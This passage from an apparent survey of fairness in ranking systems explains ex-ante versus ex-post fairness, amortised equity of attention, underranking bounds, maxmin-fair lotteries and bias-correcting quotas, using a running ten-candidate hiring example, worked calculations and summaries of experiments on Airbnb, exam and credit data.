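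The paper proves limits on how far fairness measured on a sample can differ from fairness in the whole population, a guarantee most fair-ranking methods lack. It also shows that an overall average can hide unfairness. For example, women could get better recommendations for administrative jobs and men for managerial ones, and the two gaps would cancel out. The method therefore requires parity within each job category. It sets a target for quality as well, since equally bad recommendations for everyone would satisfy parity.

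### Fair only on average

*Optimizing Group-Fair Plackett-Luce Ranking Models for Relevance and Ex-Post Fairness* (2023) distinguishes ex-ante fairness, which holds on average over the random draw, from ex-post fairness, which holds for the list that is drawn. The linear programme guarantees only ex-ante fairness. In the opening example, the minority gets 30% of recruiters' attention on average, but about a quarter of recruiters give it 90% and the rest give it 9%.

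Gorantla, Mehrotra and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling Individually-Fair Rankings that are Always Group Fair*, consider this a serious problem in hiring, where the law may require every list to be fair. The problem also affects how many places each group gets near the top. If a fair coin decides which of two equal groups fills each of the top ten places, one group gets three or fewer in about a third of the lists.

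Differences between lists average out over many readers. In the opening example, the standard deviation of the minority's share is 35 percentage points for one list and 3.5 points for the average of 100 lists. A shopping site that shows the same products thousands of times a day will come very close to its target. Methods that use past rankings can reach the target faster because they correct earlier imbalances.

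This reply doesn't help a candidate for a job that has only one recruiter. Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021), in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, concede that a coin toss between two equal candidates is fair beforehand but unfair afterwards, since only one of them gets the place. They add that nobody can check whether a single decision was really random, whereas statistical tests can expose cheating over many decisions. Basing the draw on the recruiter's identity has a similar drawback, because a recruiter who repeats the search will favour the same group every time.

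Singh and colleagues nevertheless prefer the lottery to the usual practice of picking the higher score. An employer who picks an applicant with a grade average of 3.91 over one with 3.90 is in effect also choosing at random, but by a rule that is easier to defend. Under that rule, the applicant with 3.90 loses every time the two compete, while a lottery gives both a chance.

They argue more broadly that scores are uncertain and rankings should reflect this. Suppose A scores 0.95 and B scores 0.90, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. A is then better than B with a probability of about 76%, so A should rank above B in at least 76% of lists. A program can achieve this by drawing a plausible set of true scores for all the candidates for each list and sorting by those. Singh and colleagues tested a version of the idea in a paper-recommendation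 system at a 2020 computer science conference, where half the users received fairer lists. They report high levels of fairness with a small loss of usefulness.

Another response is to choose the lists more carefully. The six-applicant example has two decompositions with the same averages, one of which has fairer individual lists. However, Gorantla and colleagues show that some tables have no decomposition made up entirely of lists that meet a given group quota, and that finding the decomposition most likely to produce such a list is NP-hard. Other methods, such as the one in *Sampling Ex-Post Group-Fair Rankings* (2022), draw only from lists that meet the quota.

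The objection is stronger when attention falls slowly. At λ = 0.1, the fixed list with the minority in positions 3, 5 and 8 already gives it 29.9% of the attention, so a lottery would add risk with little benefit to the group. At λ = 0.9, every fixed list misses the target by at least 20 points, and in the same direction each time it is used. An employer who rejects the lottery because single lists are unfair would then have to use one of those lists for everyone.

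Readers also bear some risk, since a list drawn at random may be worse than usual. Ganguly (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Risk Analysis of Stochastic Rankers*, shows that the risk depends mainly on where the relevant items start and how far the lottery moves them. Take a list of ten with one relevant item, scored by 1 divided by that item's position. If the item starts at the top and moves to another position at random, the score changes by 0.79 on average. If it starts in position 5, the average change is only 0.18. (These figures come from the sum in the paper, because its simplified formula omits a term.)

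Ganguly tested a more general version on three systems from a shared evaluation of fair search programs. The method used ten sample lists per query to predict an upper limit on how much the quality of later lists would change. The limit held for most lists but failed mainly for those whose quality changed most, where a warning would be most useful. Ganguly suggests using these predictions to discard risky lists. This would change the probabilities in the table, so a program would have to solve for fair exposure again using only the remaining lists.

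## Balancing attention over a series of rankings

A program can keep a record of past lists and make up any shortfall in attention in later ones, instead of drawing each list at random. This is the idea behind amortised fairness, which is based on the total attention over a series of rankings. Biega and colleagues developed it for individuals under the name equity of attention.

### Attention received and attention due

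In a single list, one of two equally relevant candidates must come first. Over two lists, they can swap places.

The program keeps two running totals for each candidate i. A(i) is the attention received so far. R(i) is the attention due, which grows with each list by the candidate's share of the total relevance. The series is fair when the two totals match for everyone, and the measure of unfairness is

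Σ |A(i) − R(i)|, summed over all candidates

Showing the merit ranking of the ten candidates once to a reader with λ = 0.5 gives an unfairness of 1.01, mostly because A receives 50.0% of the attention but is due 13.1%. Each repeat adds another 1.01.

If ranking quality did not matter, the best next list would sort candidates by how much attention they are owed, including what they are due from the new list. After one merit ranking, that order is F E G H D I J C B A. The table shows the average attention per list as this procedure continues.

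| Candidate | Due | Merit ranking every time | Rebalanced, 3 lists | Rebalanced, 10 lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13.1% | 50.0% | 16.8% | 15.6% |
| B | 12.4% | 25.0% | 8.7% | 12.8% |
| C | 11.7% | 12.5% | 12.6% | 12.2% |
| D | 11.0% | 6.3% | 19.8% | 12.4% |
| E (minority) | 10.3% | 3.1% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| F | 9.7% | 1.6% | 17.2% | 8.3% |
| G | 9.0% | 0.8% | 5.0% | 9.4% |
| H (minority) | 8.3% | 0.4% | 3.3% | 6.8% |
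| I | 7.6% | 0.2% | 4.8% | 6.3% |
| J (minority) | 6.9% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 6.8% |

After ten lists the total unfairness is 1.02, about the same as after one, while ranking by merit all ten times would bring it to 10.07. The minority gets 23.1% of the attention on average, close to the 25.5% its relevance warrants. Balancing attention makes the second list less useful to readers, because it puts the best candidate last and has an nDCG of 0.915.

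### Choosing the next list under a quality floor

Biega and colleagues limit the loss to readers with a floor θ, the lowest ranking quality they accept in any list. When a query arrives, an integer programme decides for every candidate i and position j whether X(i, j) is 1 (candidate i goes there) or 0. With r(i) as the attention due from the new list and w(j) as the weight of position j, it minimises

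Σ |A(i) + w(j) − R(i) − r(i)| × X(i, j), summed over all i and j

Each candidate must get exactly one position, and the discounted gain of the top k positions must be at least θ times that of the merit ranking. At θ = 1 the programme can only rearrange candidates with tied scores, and at θ = 0 it can use any order. It can be solved without knowing future queries.

Ranking 4,000 apartments would require 16 million yes-or-no variables per search, so the researchers consider only 100 candidates each time. These are the k most relevant, which ensure that some list always meets the quality floor, and those owed the most attention. Newcomers start out owed nothing, which places them between people who have had too much attention and people who have had too little. An operator can also track attention by company or brand, adding up the totals for its items, but larger organisations are then due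 more exposure. Biega and colleagues leave whether that is fair as a policy question.

Setting a quality floor θ for every list can permanently shut some candidates out. Suppose recruiters look only at the first name and θ is 0.8. Whoever comes first must have at least 80% of A's relevance, which is 0.76. Only A, B, C and D qualify, so the minority gets no attention however long the series runs. At θ = 0.5, all ten candidates can take a turn in first place.

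### Simulations and Airbnb listings

Biega and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of data:

- Three synthetic sets of 100 subjects each, with relevance that was equal for everyone, fell linearly or fell exponentially.
- Airbnb listings for Boston (3,944), Geneva (1,728) and Hong Kong (4,529), with guests' review scores as relevance.
- About 20,000 queries to StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, with the authors of the answers as the ranked subjects.

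The experiments used two attention models. In the first, the top position received all the attention, as on Uber, which by default shows a rider a single match. In the second, attention decreased geometrically with λ = 0.5 and was zero after position 5. The Airbnb experiments either repeated one ranking 20,000 times or cycled through seven rankings, each based on a different review score, for a total of 21,000 rankings.

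With equal relevance and attention only for the first position, unfairness returned to zero every 100 lists, when all 100 subjects had been first equally often. After t lists in a cycle of n, each subject is due t/n, but t subjects have received 1 and the other n − t have received nothing. Unfairness is then 2t(n − t)/n, which for 100 subjects peaks at 50 halfway through the cycle. Repeating the same list would add 1.98 each time and reach 198 after 100 lists. The quality floor made no difference, because reordering equally relevant subjects does not reduce quality.

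Strict floors limited the reduction in unfairness much more when relevance was unequal. With linearly falling scores, every floor above zero left more unfairness than having no floor, although floors below 0.8 still improved on the merit ranking. With exponentially falling scores, floors of 0.5 or more left the merit ranking unchanged. These scores apparently halved from one subject to the next. Under the paper's gain formula, the second subject would be worth only 46% as much as the first, so a floor of 0.5 or more would never let it replace the first.

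That result reversed under the geometric model. Attention then fell about as fast as the exponential scores, so the merit ranking was already nearly fair. Any floor below 1 worked well, with an occasional reordering for subjects below position 5. The result depends on how well the steepness of attention matches the spread of relevance.

The Airbnb scores were close together, with many ties at the top. When only the first position counted, unfairness came close to zero once per cycle of n lists, as in the synthetic data. In Hong Kong, one cycle takes 4,529 searches. Varying the review score helped because it put different listings at the top each time, and even θ = 1 then performed very well. Quality often fell by less than the floor allowed.

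Because the programme considered only 100 candidates, sometimes none of the listings owed the most attention could go first without breaking the quality floor. It then fell back on the most relevant listings, and unfairness grew steadily until some better listings were owed enough attention to become candidates. The experiments also assumed the attention curves and treated guests' ratings as true relevance, so they show that the method can balance attention under those assumptions, but not that hosts would earn more evenly.

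### Totals that no series can reach

Some attention targets cannot be met even by an endless series of rankings. *Introducing the Expohedron for Efficient Pareto-optimal Fairness-Utility Amortizations in Repeated Rankings* (Kletti, Renders and Loiseau, 2022) gives a test for this. When the target shares are sorted from largest to smallest, the largest must not exceed the weight of position 1, the two largest together must not exceed the weights of positions 1 and 2, and so on down the list.

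The ten candidates' relevance shares are reachable at λ = 0.1 but not at λ = 0.01, which is roughly the patience of the Jobindex recruiters. At λ = 0.01, the first position in a list of ten gets only 10.5% of the attention, and A is due 13.1%. A very patient reader therefore gives the best candidates less than their proportional share, even if they are always on top. To fix this, Kletti and colleagues blend the target with equal attention until it becomes reachable.

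They also show how to reach any achievable target using no more distinct lists than there are items, and they recommend planning the order in which the lists appear. If two lists should each appear half the time, ten random draws have only about a one-in-four chance of splitting evenly, whereas alternating the lists guarantees an even split.

When the target proportions are unequal, the program can do the same by keeping a counter for each list. It shows the list with the lowest counter and then raises that counter by 1 divided by the list's target proportion. In the earlier example with λ = 0.9, E should come first for 26% of recruiters. With planned delivery, the number of recruiters in any 100 who see E first stays within about one of 26, while with random draws it has a standard deviation of 4.4.

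On two public search datasets, planned delivery approached the target faster than random draws. A simpler method was faster still. Before each list is made, it adds a bonus to the relevance of items that have received too little attention so far. This method came very close to the best possible trade-off between fairness and quality, but it isn't guaranteed to do so every time.

### Steep attention needs more lists

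Sapiezynski and colleagues examined a dating service that reshuffled its results. Using one author's account on the service, they ran the same query every 15 minutes for a week and collected 672 lists of 100 profiles, drawn from 4,407 people. Software inferred race from the photos. People it classified as Black made up 13% of the 4,407 and, on average, 16% of each list.

To judge several lists together, the researchers calculated the proportion of lists with a Black profile at each position and multiplied these proportions by the attention weights. Lists that are unfair individually can be fair together, and combinations of more lists were fair more often. The researchers needed to combine more lists when attention fell more steeply with position.

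A short calculation shows why. Suppose a site fills every position at random, with probability p of choosing a Black profile. In long lists with geometric attention, the group's average attention share over m lists has a standard deviation of

√( p(1 − p) × λ / ((2 − λ) × m) )

With p = 16%, reducing this to two percentage points takes about 18 lists at λ = 0.1, 112 at λ = 0.5 and 275 at λ = 0.9. A patient reader sees many profiles in each list, so chance differences even out within it, while a reader who looks only at the top gets little more than one draw per list.

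The dating result is weaker evidence of fairness than it may seem. The target was the share of Black profiles that the site chose to display, so any reshuffling within the lists that ignored race would eventually meet it. The target also covers only the group's total attention. The 672 lists had 67,200 places, about 15 per person, and a few profiles could still get most of the group's attention even if the total were fair.

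### When equal totals hide differences

A total also does not show how attention is spread over time. Suppose a candidate is due 20% of the attention in each of ten lists. One series gives them 20% every time, and another gives them all the attention in two lists and none in the other eight. Both series give the candidate a total equal to the attention of two full lists, so they are equivalent under equity of attention.

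Balagopalan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What's in a Query*, compare whole distributions. They treat attention as a chance event, in which a reader either notices the candidate or does not, and ask how the number of times the candidate is noticed would vary. In the steady series this number averages 2 with a standard deviation of 1.26, which matches what the candidate's relevance implies. In the uneven series it is always 2. One of their measures compares each series with the distribution that relevance implies, adding the squared difference in averages to the squared difference in standard deviations. The steady series scores 0 and the uneven one 1.6.

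The uneven series is not obviously worse. The steady one leaves an 11% chance that no reader ever notices the candidate, while the uneven one guarantees two looks, which a job seeker might well prefer. Another of their measures, the Wasserstein distance, has a different weakness. It sorts a candidate's attention shares and due shares separately before comparing them, so attention for the wrong query can offset missing attention on the right one.

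Balagopalan and colleagues also judge a series by its worst-treated individual, whereas Biega and colleagues add up everyone's gaps. They prove that, for a class of measures, the worst-off group's unfairness can't exceed the worst-off individual's. The simplest case is the gap between average attention and average relevance. A group's gap is the mean of its members' gaps, so it can't be larger than the largest of them.

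The guarantee limits group unfairness, but group unfairness can still rise up to that limit. On one synthetic dataset, reordering by the simple gap measure cut the worst individual gap by 62% but raised the worst group gap by 36%. On reviews of about 6,200 doctors, the same method cut the individual gap by 70% and the group gap by 62%, while the method of Biega and colleagues cut the individual gap by 28% and raised the group gap by 8%. The newer method did worse on the older method's measure, so protecting the worst-off person means giving up some average fairness.

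### What a unit of attention is worth

Attention that looks fair in total can still be unfair if some people get theirs from unfavorable queries. Balagopalan and colleagues give the example of a group of equally relevant doctors where the only woman appears only for queries such as "rude" and "bad dentist". They call this fairwashing, because the ranking seems fairer than it is.

Their remedy is to multiply both the attention received and the attention due by the query's polarity, a number from −1 for a damaging query to 1 for a flattering one. Suppose two equally relevant dentists each come first once, one for "good dentist" and the other for "rude dentist", and only the first position counts. Without polarity, each receives 1 unit of attention and is due 1. With polarity, they receive 1 and −1 and are both due 0, so the scores reflect the unequal treatment. Under this rule, a dentist whose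 reviews match "rude" is still due a share of the attention from that query.

The method requires queries labelled by polarity. The researchers labelled them by hand for the doctor reviews and used a sentiment classifier for a set of Wikipedia searches. Every fairness measure they tested changed when they took polarity into account.

The value of attention can also change over time. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Exposure*, point out that a restaurant gains more from nearby users at peak times than from the same exposure later, and that a news story earns most when it is new. They multiply exposure by the income it is expected to bring at that moment, and require each item's total income to be proportional to its relevance. In simulations calibrated with advertising and online-shopping records, their algorithm distributed income more fairly than adapted versions of earlier methods.

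A planned order of rankings can repeatedly favor one item. If two restaurants strictly alternate at the top and searches happen to arrive in a regular daily pattern, the same restaurant could get the lunch crowd every day. Drawing the order at random for each search would not create this recurring advantage.

### Fair in every list or fair in total

Some methods require fairness within every list. *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance* (Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can hurt readers with different tastes without giving any item more attention. Suppose ten readers each see one recommendation from ten items. Each reader has a different favourite, which they value at 1, and they value every other item at 1/9. Showing everyone their favourite gives each reader a value of 1 and shows each item exactly once, so all items already get equal total attention.

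If each reader's own recommendation must be fair to all ten items, every item must have a 10% chance of appearing in it. A reader's expected value is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2, a loss of 80%. Each item still appears once on average across the ten readers. With d + 1 readers and d + 1 items, the expected value is 2/(d + 1), so the loss grows with the size of the market.

Exposure in proportion to relevance within every list does less damage. The favourite then appears half the time and each other item 1/(2d) of the time, which gives readers 1/2 + 1/(2d), or 0.56 for ten readers. (The paper prints 1/2 + 1/d, because its probabilities add up to more than 1.)

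The example depends on the readers' tastes fitting together perfectly. If all ten readers had the same favourite, equal attention would make the rankings less useful to them, however the program counted attention. Do and colleagues add that fairness in every list may make sense in some contexts. Hiring for a single post is a plausible example.

They also criticise equity of attention, which gives items attention in proportion to their quality. They construct cases in which pursuing it leaves readers with about five sixths of the value they could have had and also makes exposure more unequal. Their alternative maximises a sum in which extra attention counts for more when an item has had little, and extra value counts for more when a reader has had little. The resulting rankings can never be improved for the worse-off readers without a loss to items, or for the worse-off items without a loss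 to readers.

### Items that seldom appear

Compensation works only for items that appear again in later rankings. Biega and colleagues note that balancing attention takes longer in the StackExchange data, where each author appeared in relatively few rankings. Shared evaluations can avoid this problem by repeating queries. In the test described in *Overview of the TREC 2019 Fair Ranking Track* (2020), each participating team received several copies of the same query and could return a different list each time. Authors' exposure was then added up for each query and across all queries.

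Lotteries don't solve the problem, because their results vary most when there are few draws. Vardasbi, Sarvi and de Rijke (2022), in *Probabilistic Permutation Graph Search*, found that the Plackett–Luce lottery could be improved for queries that users seldom repeat. Their method starts from a reference list and learns, for each pair of items, the probability of reversing their order. The reference can be the fairest single list found during the search, so there is a good list to show even if the query is never repeated. The method gave fairer results than Plackett–Luce for queries asked once and did about as well for frequently repeated ones.

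Another option is to count attention over a wider set of rankings, but each way of doing so has a drawback. Summing over different queries credits people for appearing in rankings where they may have little to gain. Summing over a group lets the attention E received make up for attention J never received.

The running account also favours those who start at the top. When nobody is owed any attention, the merit ranking minimises unfairness, so the strongest candidates get the most attention first and the others wait. If the employer in the example fills the job after three recruiters have searched, J has averaged 2.4% of the attention instead of the 6.9% due, and the minority as a whole has received 15.2% instead of 25.5%.

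## What group-fair rankings cost individuals

An employer who ranks candidates once for one job can't use later rankings to make up for a shortfall in attention. Fairness between groups can then leave individuals worse off, because attention may be very unequal within a group and people with high scores may lose their positions to people with lower scores.

### Inequality inside a group

At λ = 0.5, the list that comes closest to parity has one A item, then five B items, then four A items. The first A item gets 50.0% of the attention. The other four A items share 1.5%, and the last of them gets 0.1%.

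Every fixed ranking of the ten people uses the same ten attention weights, so reordering the people can't make attention more equal or change its variance. That variance is the sum of the variance between the groups' averages and the variance within the groups. Attention parity makes the averages equal, so all of the variance is then within the groups. In the merit ranking of the ten job candidates, the gap between minority and majority accounts for only 23% of the variance at λ = 0.1 and 14% at λ = 0.5, so most of the inequality is already within the groups.

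A lottery inside each group makes attention more equal between individuals. If the program keeps the pattern of one A, five B and four A but shuffles the members within each group for every reader, each A can expect 10.3% of the attention and each B 9.7%. Each group's share stays the same in every list. Ranking quality falls, because the order inside a group no longer depends on relevance. Shuffling only people with nearly equal scores would reduce quality less.

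Ferrara points out that exposure depends on group membership, not skill, so it cannot detect a bad order inside a group. Ferrara's alternative counts ordering mistakes over every pair that includes at least one group member. In one of Ferrara's examples, a fairness-aware version of PageRank made the two groups' results overlap, but the errors inside the groups were higher.

An operator also can't measure one kind of fairness and infer the other. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* checked whether measures of fairness to individual users rank recommendation models in the same order as measures of fairness to groups of users. No individual measure did so consistently. The closest match had a rank correlation between 0.71 and 0.79, and the paper treats two measures as interchangeable only above 0.9.

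### Underranking

*On the Problem of Underranking in Group-Fair Ranking* (Gorantla, Deshpande and Louis, 2020) measures how far a fair ranking pushes people down. A ranking has underranking γ if no item's position is more than γ times its position in the merit ranking. In the list that comes closest to parity for the ten candidates at λ = 0.5 (A E B C H J D F G I), D falls from position 4 to 7. No candidate falls by a larger factor, so the underranking is 7/4, or 1.75.

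A limit on underranking also limits how many of the best items can drop out of the top. If underranking is 2, the five best items can fall no lower than position 10, so at least five of the original top ten remain in the top ten.

A ranking with a higher nDCG can have worse underranking. Swapping A and B gives an nDCG of 0.995 and an underranking of 2. Moving J up to position 4 gives a lower nDCG, 0.992, but nobody falls by a factor of more than 1.25.

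The attention an item loses when it drops in the ranking depends on the attention curve. Under geometric attention, an item that drops d places keeps (1 − λ)^d of its attention. The table shows the share of attention that an item loses when its rank doubles.

| Move | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 10% | 50% | 90% | 37% |
| 3 to 6 | 27% | 87.5% | 99.9% | 29% |
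| 10 to 20 | 65% | 99.9% | nearly 100% | 21% |
| 50 to 100 | 99.5% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 15% |

The same underranking can therefore mean that an item loses a little of its attention or nearly all of it. When an item's rank is multiplied by a fixed factor, it loses the same fraction of attention at every rank only if attention falls as a power of the rank. For example, if attention at rank k is proportional to 1/k, doubling the rank always halves the attention. Under geometric attention, an item loses the same fraction whenever it moves down a fixed number of places, so the number of places is a better measure for that curve.

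Underranking can also fail to identify who loses the most attention. In the list above, D loses 87.5% of its attention, or only 5.5 percentage points. B moves from position 2 to position 3, an underranking of 1.5, and loses 12.5 points.

#### Why some underranking is unavoidable

Suppose a quota lets each of two groups fill at most half of every block of positions, and the 100 best items all belong to one group. If underranking is γ, all 100 must fit into the top 100γ positions. Their group may hold only 50γ of those positions, so 50γ must be at least 100 and γ must be at least 2.

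In general, if a group can hold at most a share c of each block, the worst-case factor by which one of its items falls in the ranking is at least 1/c. A quota that reserves 30% of every block for the minority leaves the majority at most 70%, so some majority items may have to fall by a factor of 1.43. If the quota also caps the minority at 30%, the worst case rises to 3.33, and the people who fall that far are strong minority candidates. The same problem moved E from first place to second under exact attention parity.

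These figures apply when the merit ranking puts one whole group above the other. If the groups are already well mixed, nobody needs to move much.

#### The algorithm

Gorantla and colleagues apply their quotas to every run of k consecutive positions, not only to the top k. If an employer hires the first few people, the rest of the list still meets the quotas.

Suppose each block of ten may hold at most six people from either of two groups. The algorithm takes the merit ranking six people at a time and puts each six at the start of a new block, leaving the last four positions empty. The person in rank 7 moves to position 11, and the person in rank 13 moves to position 21. Nobody's position number grows by a factor of more than 10/6, or about 1.67, and no algorithm can guarantee a smaller factor under this quota.

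The algorithm then works down from the top and fills each empty position with the next person whose group may take it, favouring groups below their minimum. Finally, it closes any remaining gaps. After the first step people only move up, so the limit of 1.67 still holds. If the quota must hold for every ten consecutive positions, not just for each separate block, the algorithm uses smaller blocks and both guarantees become slightly looser.

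#### Tests on credit and crime scores

Gorantla and colleagues tested the algorithm on credit scores for 1,000 German adults and on COMPAS reoffending scores for nearly 7,000 American defendants. The protected groups were people under 25 (15% of the credit data), people under 35, women (19% of the COMPAS data) and Black defendants (55%). They compared it with methods including FA\*IR and the exact quota method that Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi published in 2017.

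The expected trade-off appeared in both datasets. Underranking got worse as the required share of women among the defendants rose from 15 percentage points below their share of the data to 20 points above it. When the protected group was Black defendants, the exact method had almost the same nDCG and group shares as the new algorithm but much worse underranking. The exact method maximises the total value of the list, which is the same whether one person bears the whole loss or many people share it.

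FA\*IR generally matched the new algorithm on underranking but placed fewer people from the protected group, partly because it is designed to tolerate any shortfall that chance could explain. With quotas on the top 1,000 places of the credit data, the new algorithm took 1.8 seconds, FA\*IR took 3.5 and the exact method took 301.

In a further test, the researchers reversed the scores, which put too many members of the protected groups at the top, and used the quota as a cap. The new algorithm again had lower underranking than the exact method, this time sparing members of the protected groups from large drops in rank.

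### Sharing the loss by lottery

Even when the largest fall is limited, particular people still bear it. *Maxmin-Fair Ranking* (García-Soriano and Bonchi, 2021) follows the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequalities should benefit the worst off. It uses a lottery over lists that all meet the quota, chosen so that the person with the largest expected loss loses as little as possible. Among the lotteries that achieve this, it selects the best for the second worst-off person, and so on.

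The example has four men (M1 to M4) and four women (W1 to W4). Their scores, in merit order, are M1 0.97, M2 0.93, W1 0.89, M3 0.81, M4 0.73, W2 0.72, W3 0.64 and W4 0.62. Each gender must hold at least half the places, rounded down, in the top three and in every longer top segment. The merit ranking breaks this rule because it has only one woman in the top four and two in the top six.

| Ranking | Order |
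|---|---|
| Merit ranking | M1 M2 W1 M3 M4 W2 W3 W4 |
| Best single list | M1 M2 W1 W2 M3 W3 M4 W4 |
| Lottery, 25% | M1 M3 W1 W3 M2 W2 M4 W4 |
| Lottery, 50% | M2 M1 W1 W2 M3 W4 M4 W3 |
| Lottery, 6.25% | M2 M1 W1 W3 M4 W2 M3 W4 |
| Lottery, 18.75% | M4 M1 W1 W3 M2 W2 M3 W4 |

In the best single list, M3 loses one place, M4 loses two, and M1 and M2 lose nothing. No valid list has a smaller worst loss, because some man must drop at least two places to let three women into the top six. With the lottery, each man loses 0.75 places on average. W2, W3 and W4 each gain one place, and W1 stays where she was. The lottery is as good as possible, because the quota costs the four men at least three places in total. (The paper prints the 50% list with M4 last and W3 before him. That order would cost M4 1.25 places on average, and swapping the two gives the 0.75 that the paper reports.)

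Individuals who lose the same number of places can see very different changes in attention. At λ = 0.5, M1's expected attention falls from 50.2% to 31.4%. M4 also loses places overall, but his expected attention more than triples, from 3.1% to 10.2%, because he comes first in 18.75% of the lists.

García-Soriano and Bonchi let the user measure a loss in places, in the logarithm of the ratio between the old and new positions (which corresponds to underranking), or in attention. If the loss is measured in attention at λ = 0.5, each man loses 1.4 percentage points under the best lottery, while under the single list M3 loses 3.1 points and M1 and M2 lose nothing. The researchers leave open which measure is right, but the choice determines who bears the loss.

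#### How the lottery is found

The algorithm can't try every lottery, so it builds one step by step. It gives extra weight to the people who do worst under the current mix of lists and finds the valid list that is best for them. With caps only, it can find that list simply by going down the positions and giving each to the person with the most weight whose group still has room. It then adds the new list to the mix, adjusts the probabilities and repeats.

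The resulting lottery respects merit within each group on average. If a stronger woman were doing worse than a weaker one ranked above her in some list, swapping them in that list would help the stronger woman without affecting the quota. With two groups, the lottery also gives the m worst-off people together at least as much as any other valid lottery, for every m. It therefore minimises the gap between the people who gain most and those who lose most.

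García-Soriano and Bonchi recommend publishing the whole lottery, so that everyone can check their expected position, and then drawing the list in public. This suits one-off decisions such as university admissions. It also partly addresses the worry that nobody can tell whether a single decision was really random.

#### Exam results

The method was tested on the 1,000 best-scoring men and 1,000 best-scoring women in the 2009 entrance exam of the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs). Only four of the top 100 were women. The quota required women to make up roughly a share α of every top segment.

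| | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest loss, best single list | 44 places | 180 places | 358 places |
| Largest expected loss, lottery | 27 places | 96 places | 186 places |
| Quality (DCG) lost by using the lottery | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.9% |

At α = 0.3, the lottery also reduced the gap between the largest gain and the largest loss from 1,192 places to 373, by moving most of the men down by about the same number of places. Gains and losses sum to zero in every list, so the lottery spreads the burden more evenly but does not reduce it.

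The small drop in quality does not rule out large losses for individuals, because DCG's position weights fall slowly and, with 2,000 people in the list, changes near the top make up only a small part of the total. An average loss of 186 places hardly matters to someone who was 900th. For the top scorer, it could mean either a small chance of a very long fall or a regular place in the second hundred, and the average would be the same in both cases.

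On law-school admission scores, where 362 of the top 1,000 were women, the quota moved individuals down only a little with either method. At α = 0.3, the largest loss was 10 places for the single list and 5.5 for the lottery, with the same DCG. How much individuals lose depends mainly on how far apart the groups' scores are.

### Individual chances with a quota in every list

The maxmin lottery protects the worst-off person but doesn't guarantee anyone a particular chance of a good position. Gorantla and colleagues, who objected to lists that are fair only on average, add such guarantees in *Sampling Individually-Fair Rankings that are Always Group Fair* (2023). They describe two candidates with the same skin tone and almost the same estimated score. A ranking that maximises quality under a group quota puts the lower-scoring candidate below the other for every recruiter, even if the difference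 in their scores is an estimation error.

The method divides the list into blocks, such as pages of search results, and sets a minimum probability that each candidate appears on each page. These minimums can come from the uncertainty in the scores. For example, a candidate with a 40% chance of truly belonging on the first page should appear there in at least 40% of lists. Every list must also meet the group quota on every page.

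Some tables of probabilities can't be split into lists that each meet the quota, so Gorantla and colleagues ignore the order inside each page at first:

1. Linear programming finds the best table of probabilities for persons and positions that meets the conditions on average.
2. The program adds up each person's probabilities within each page, which gives a smaller table of persons and pages.
3. It splits the smaller table into assignments of people to pages. A mathematical property of these tables guarantees that there is always a way to do this so that every assignment meets the quota.
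4. It draws one assignment at random and sorts each page by relevance.

Both kinds of fairness survive the last step because they concern only who is on which page. Ranking quality may suffer, because the final lists can have a different order within a page from the one the linear programme chose. The paper proves that the expected quality is at least a fixed fraction of the best possible. For pages of k positions with weights v₁, v₂ and so on, that fraction is

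(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₖ) / (k × v₁)

This fraction is the average weight on the first page divided by the weight of the top position. It is close to 1 if attention is flat, and the order within a page then hardly matters. If attention is steep, the top position is worth far more than the rest, so putting a worse item there can lose most of the value.

| Positions per page | Logarithmic | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 |
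|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 95% | 75% | 55% |
| 4 | 64% | 86% | 47% | 28% |
| 10 | 45% | 65% | 20% | 11% |

The worst cases involve a few items with very large scores, and the guarantee is stronger when scores are closer together. For scores between 0.50 and 0.95, as in the ten-candidate example, it rises from 47% to 65% for pages of four at λ = 0.5.

In experiments with synthetic scores, Google image results for occupations and chess ratings, the method lost at most 6% of quality compared with the other methods. Every list met its quota, and everyone got their minimum chances. A method that guaranteed only the individual chances broke the quota in nearly every list, and a fixed list that met the quota fell at least 80% short of the individual minimums. All the experiments used logarithmic weights, so they don't show how much quality the method loses when attention falls steeply down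 the list.

The individual guarantee is also weak when readers' attention falls quickly down the list. Because the method sorts each page by relevance, the lower-scoring of the two near-equal candidates always comes second when both are on the same page. Someone who always appears tenth on a first page of ten gets at most 0.1% of the attention at λ = 0.5. Pages of one position would fix this, but every list would then have to meet the quota at every position, which is impossible to do fairly because one person can't be divided between groups.

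In *Individually Fair Ranking*, Bower, Eftekhari and colleagues (2020) train a ranker to place minority items next to similar majority items, which they consider a more precise aim than a basic level of exposure. Like any form of individual fairness, their method depends on how similarity is defined.

### When the merit ranking is the wrong baseline

Underranking and the maxmin lottery both measure losses relative to the merit ranking, so they assume that people deserved their original positions. Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2020), in *Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, instead assume that scores are biased against minority candidates. In their model, each minority candidate's score is the true value multiplied by a bias factor β between 0 and 1. They cite research on managerial jobs in which women needed about twice as much proof of ability as men to be rated equally.

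Suppose β is 0.8 for the ten candidates. E's true value is then 0.94, H's is 0.75 and J's is 0.63. The true ranking is A E B C D H F G J I, with the minority in positions 2, 6 and 9. The list with the minority in positions 3, 5 and 8 seemed to push D down from 4 to 6, an underranking of 1.5. Measured against the true ranking, D falls only from 5 to 6. E now has the strongest complaint, because E is third instead of second.

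The effect on ranking quality also reverses. With the true values, the merit ranking has an nDCG of 0.994 and the list with the minority in positions 3, 5 and 8 has 0.998. The two lists have equal nDCG when β is about 0.87, so if the program understates minority candidates' value by more than about 13%, the fairer list is also better for the employer.

#### Quotas that undo bias

Celis and colleagues prove that for any set of true values, there are minimum counts that restore the best possible list, however strong the bias. These are the counts in the true ranking. Since everyone in a group has the same bias factor, the order inside each group is already right, and the counts put each group's members back in the right positions. However, setting these counts requires knowing the true ranking.

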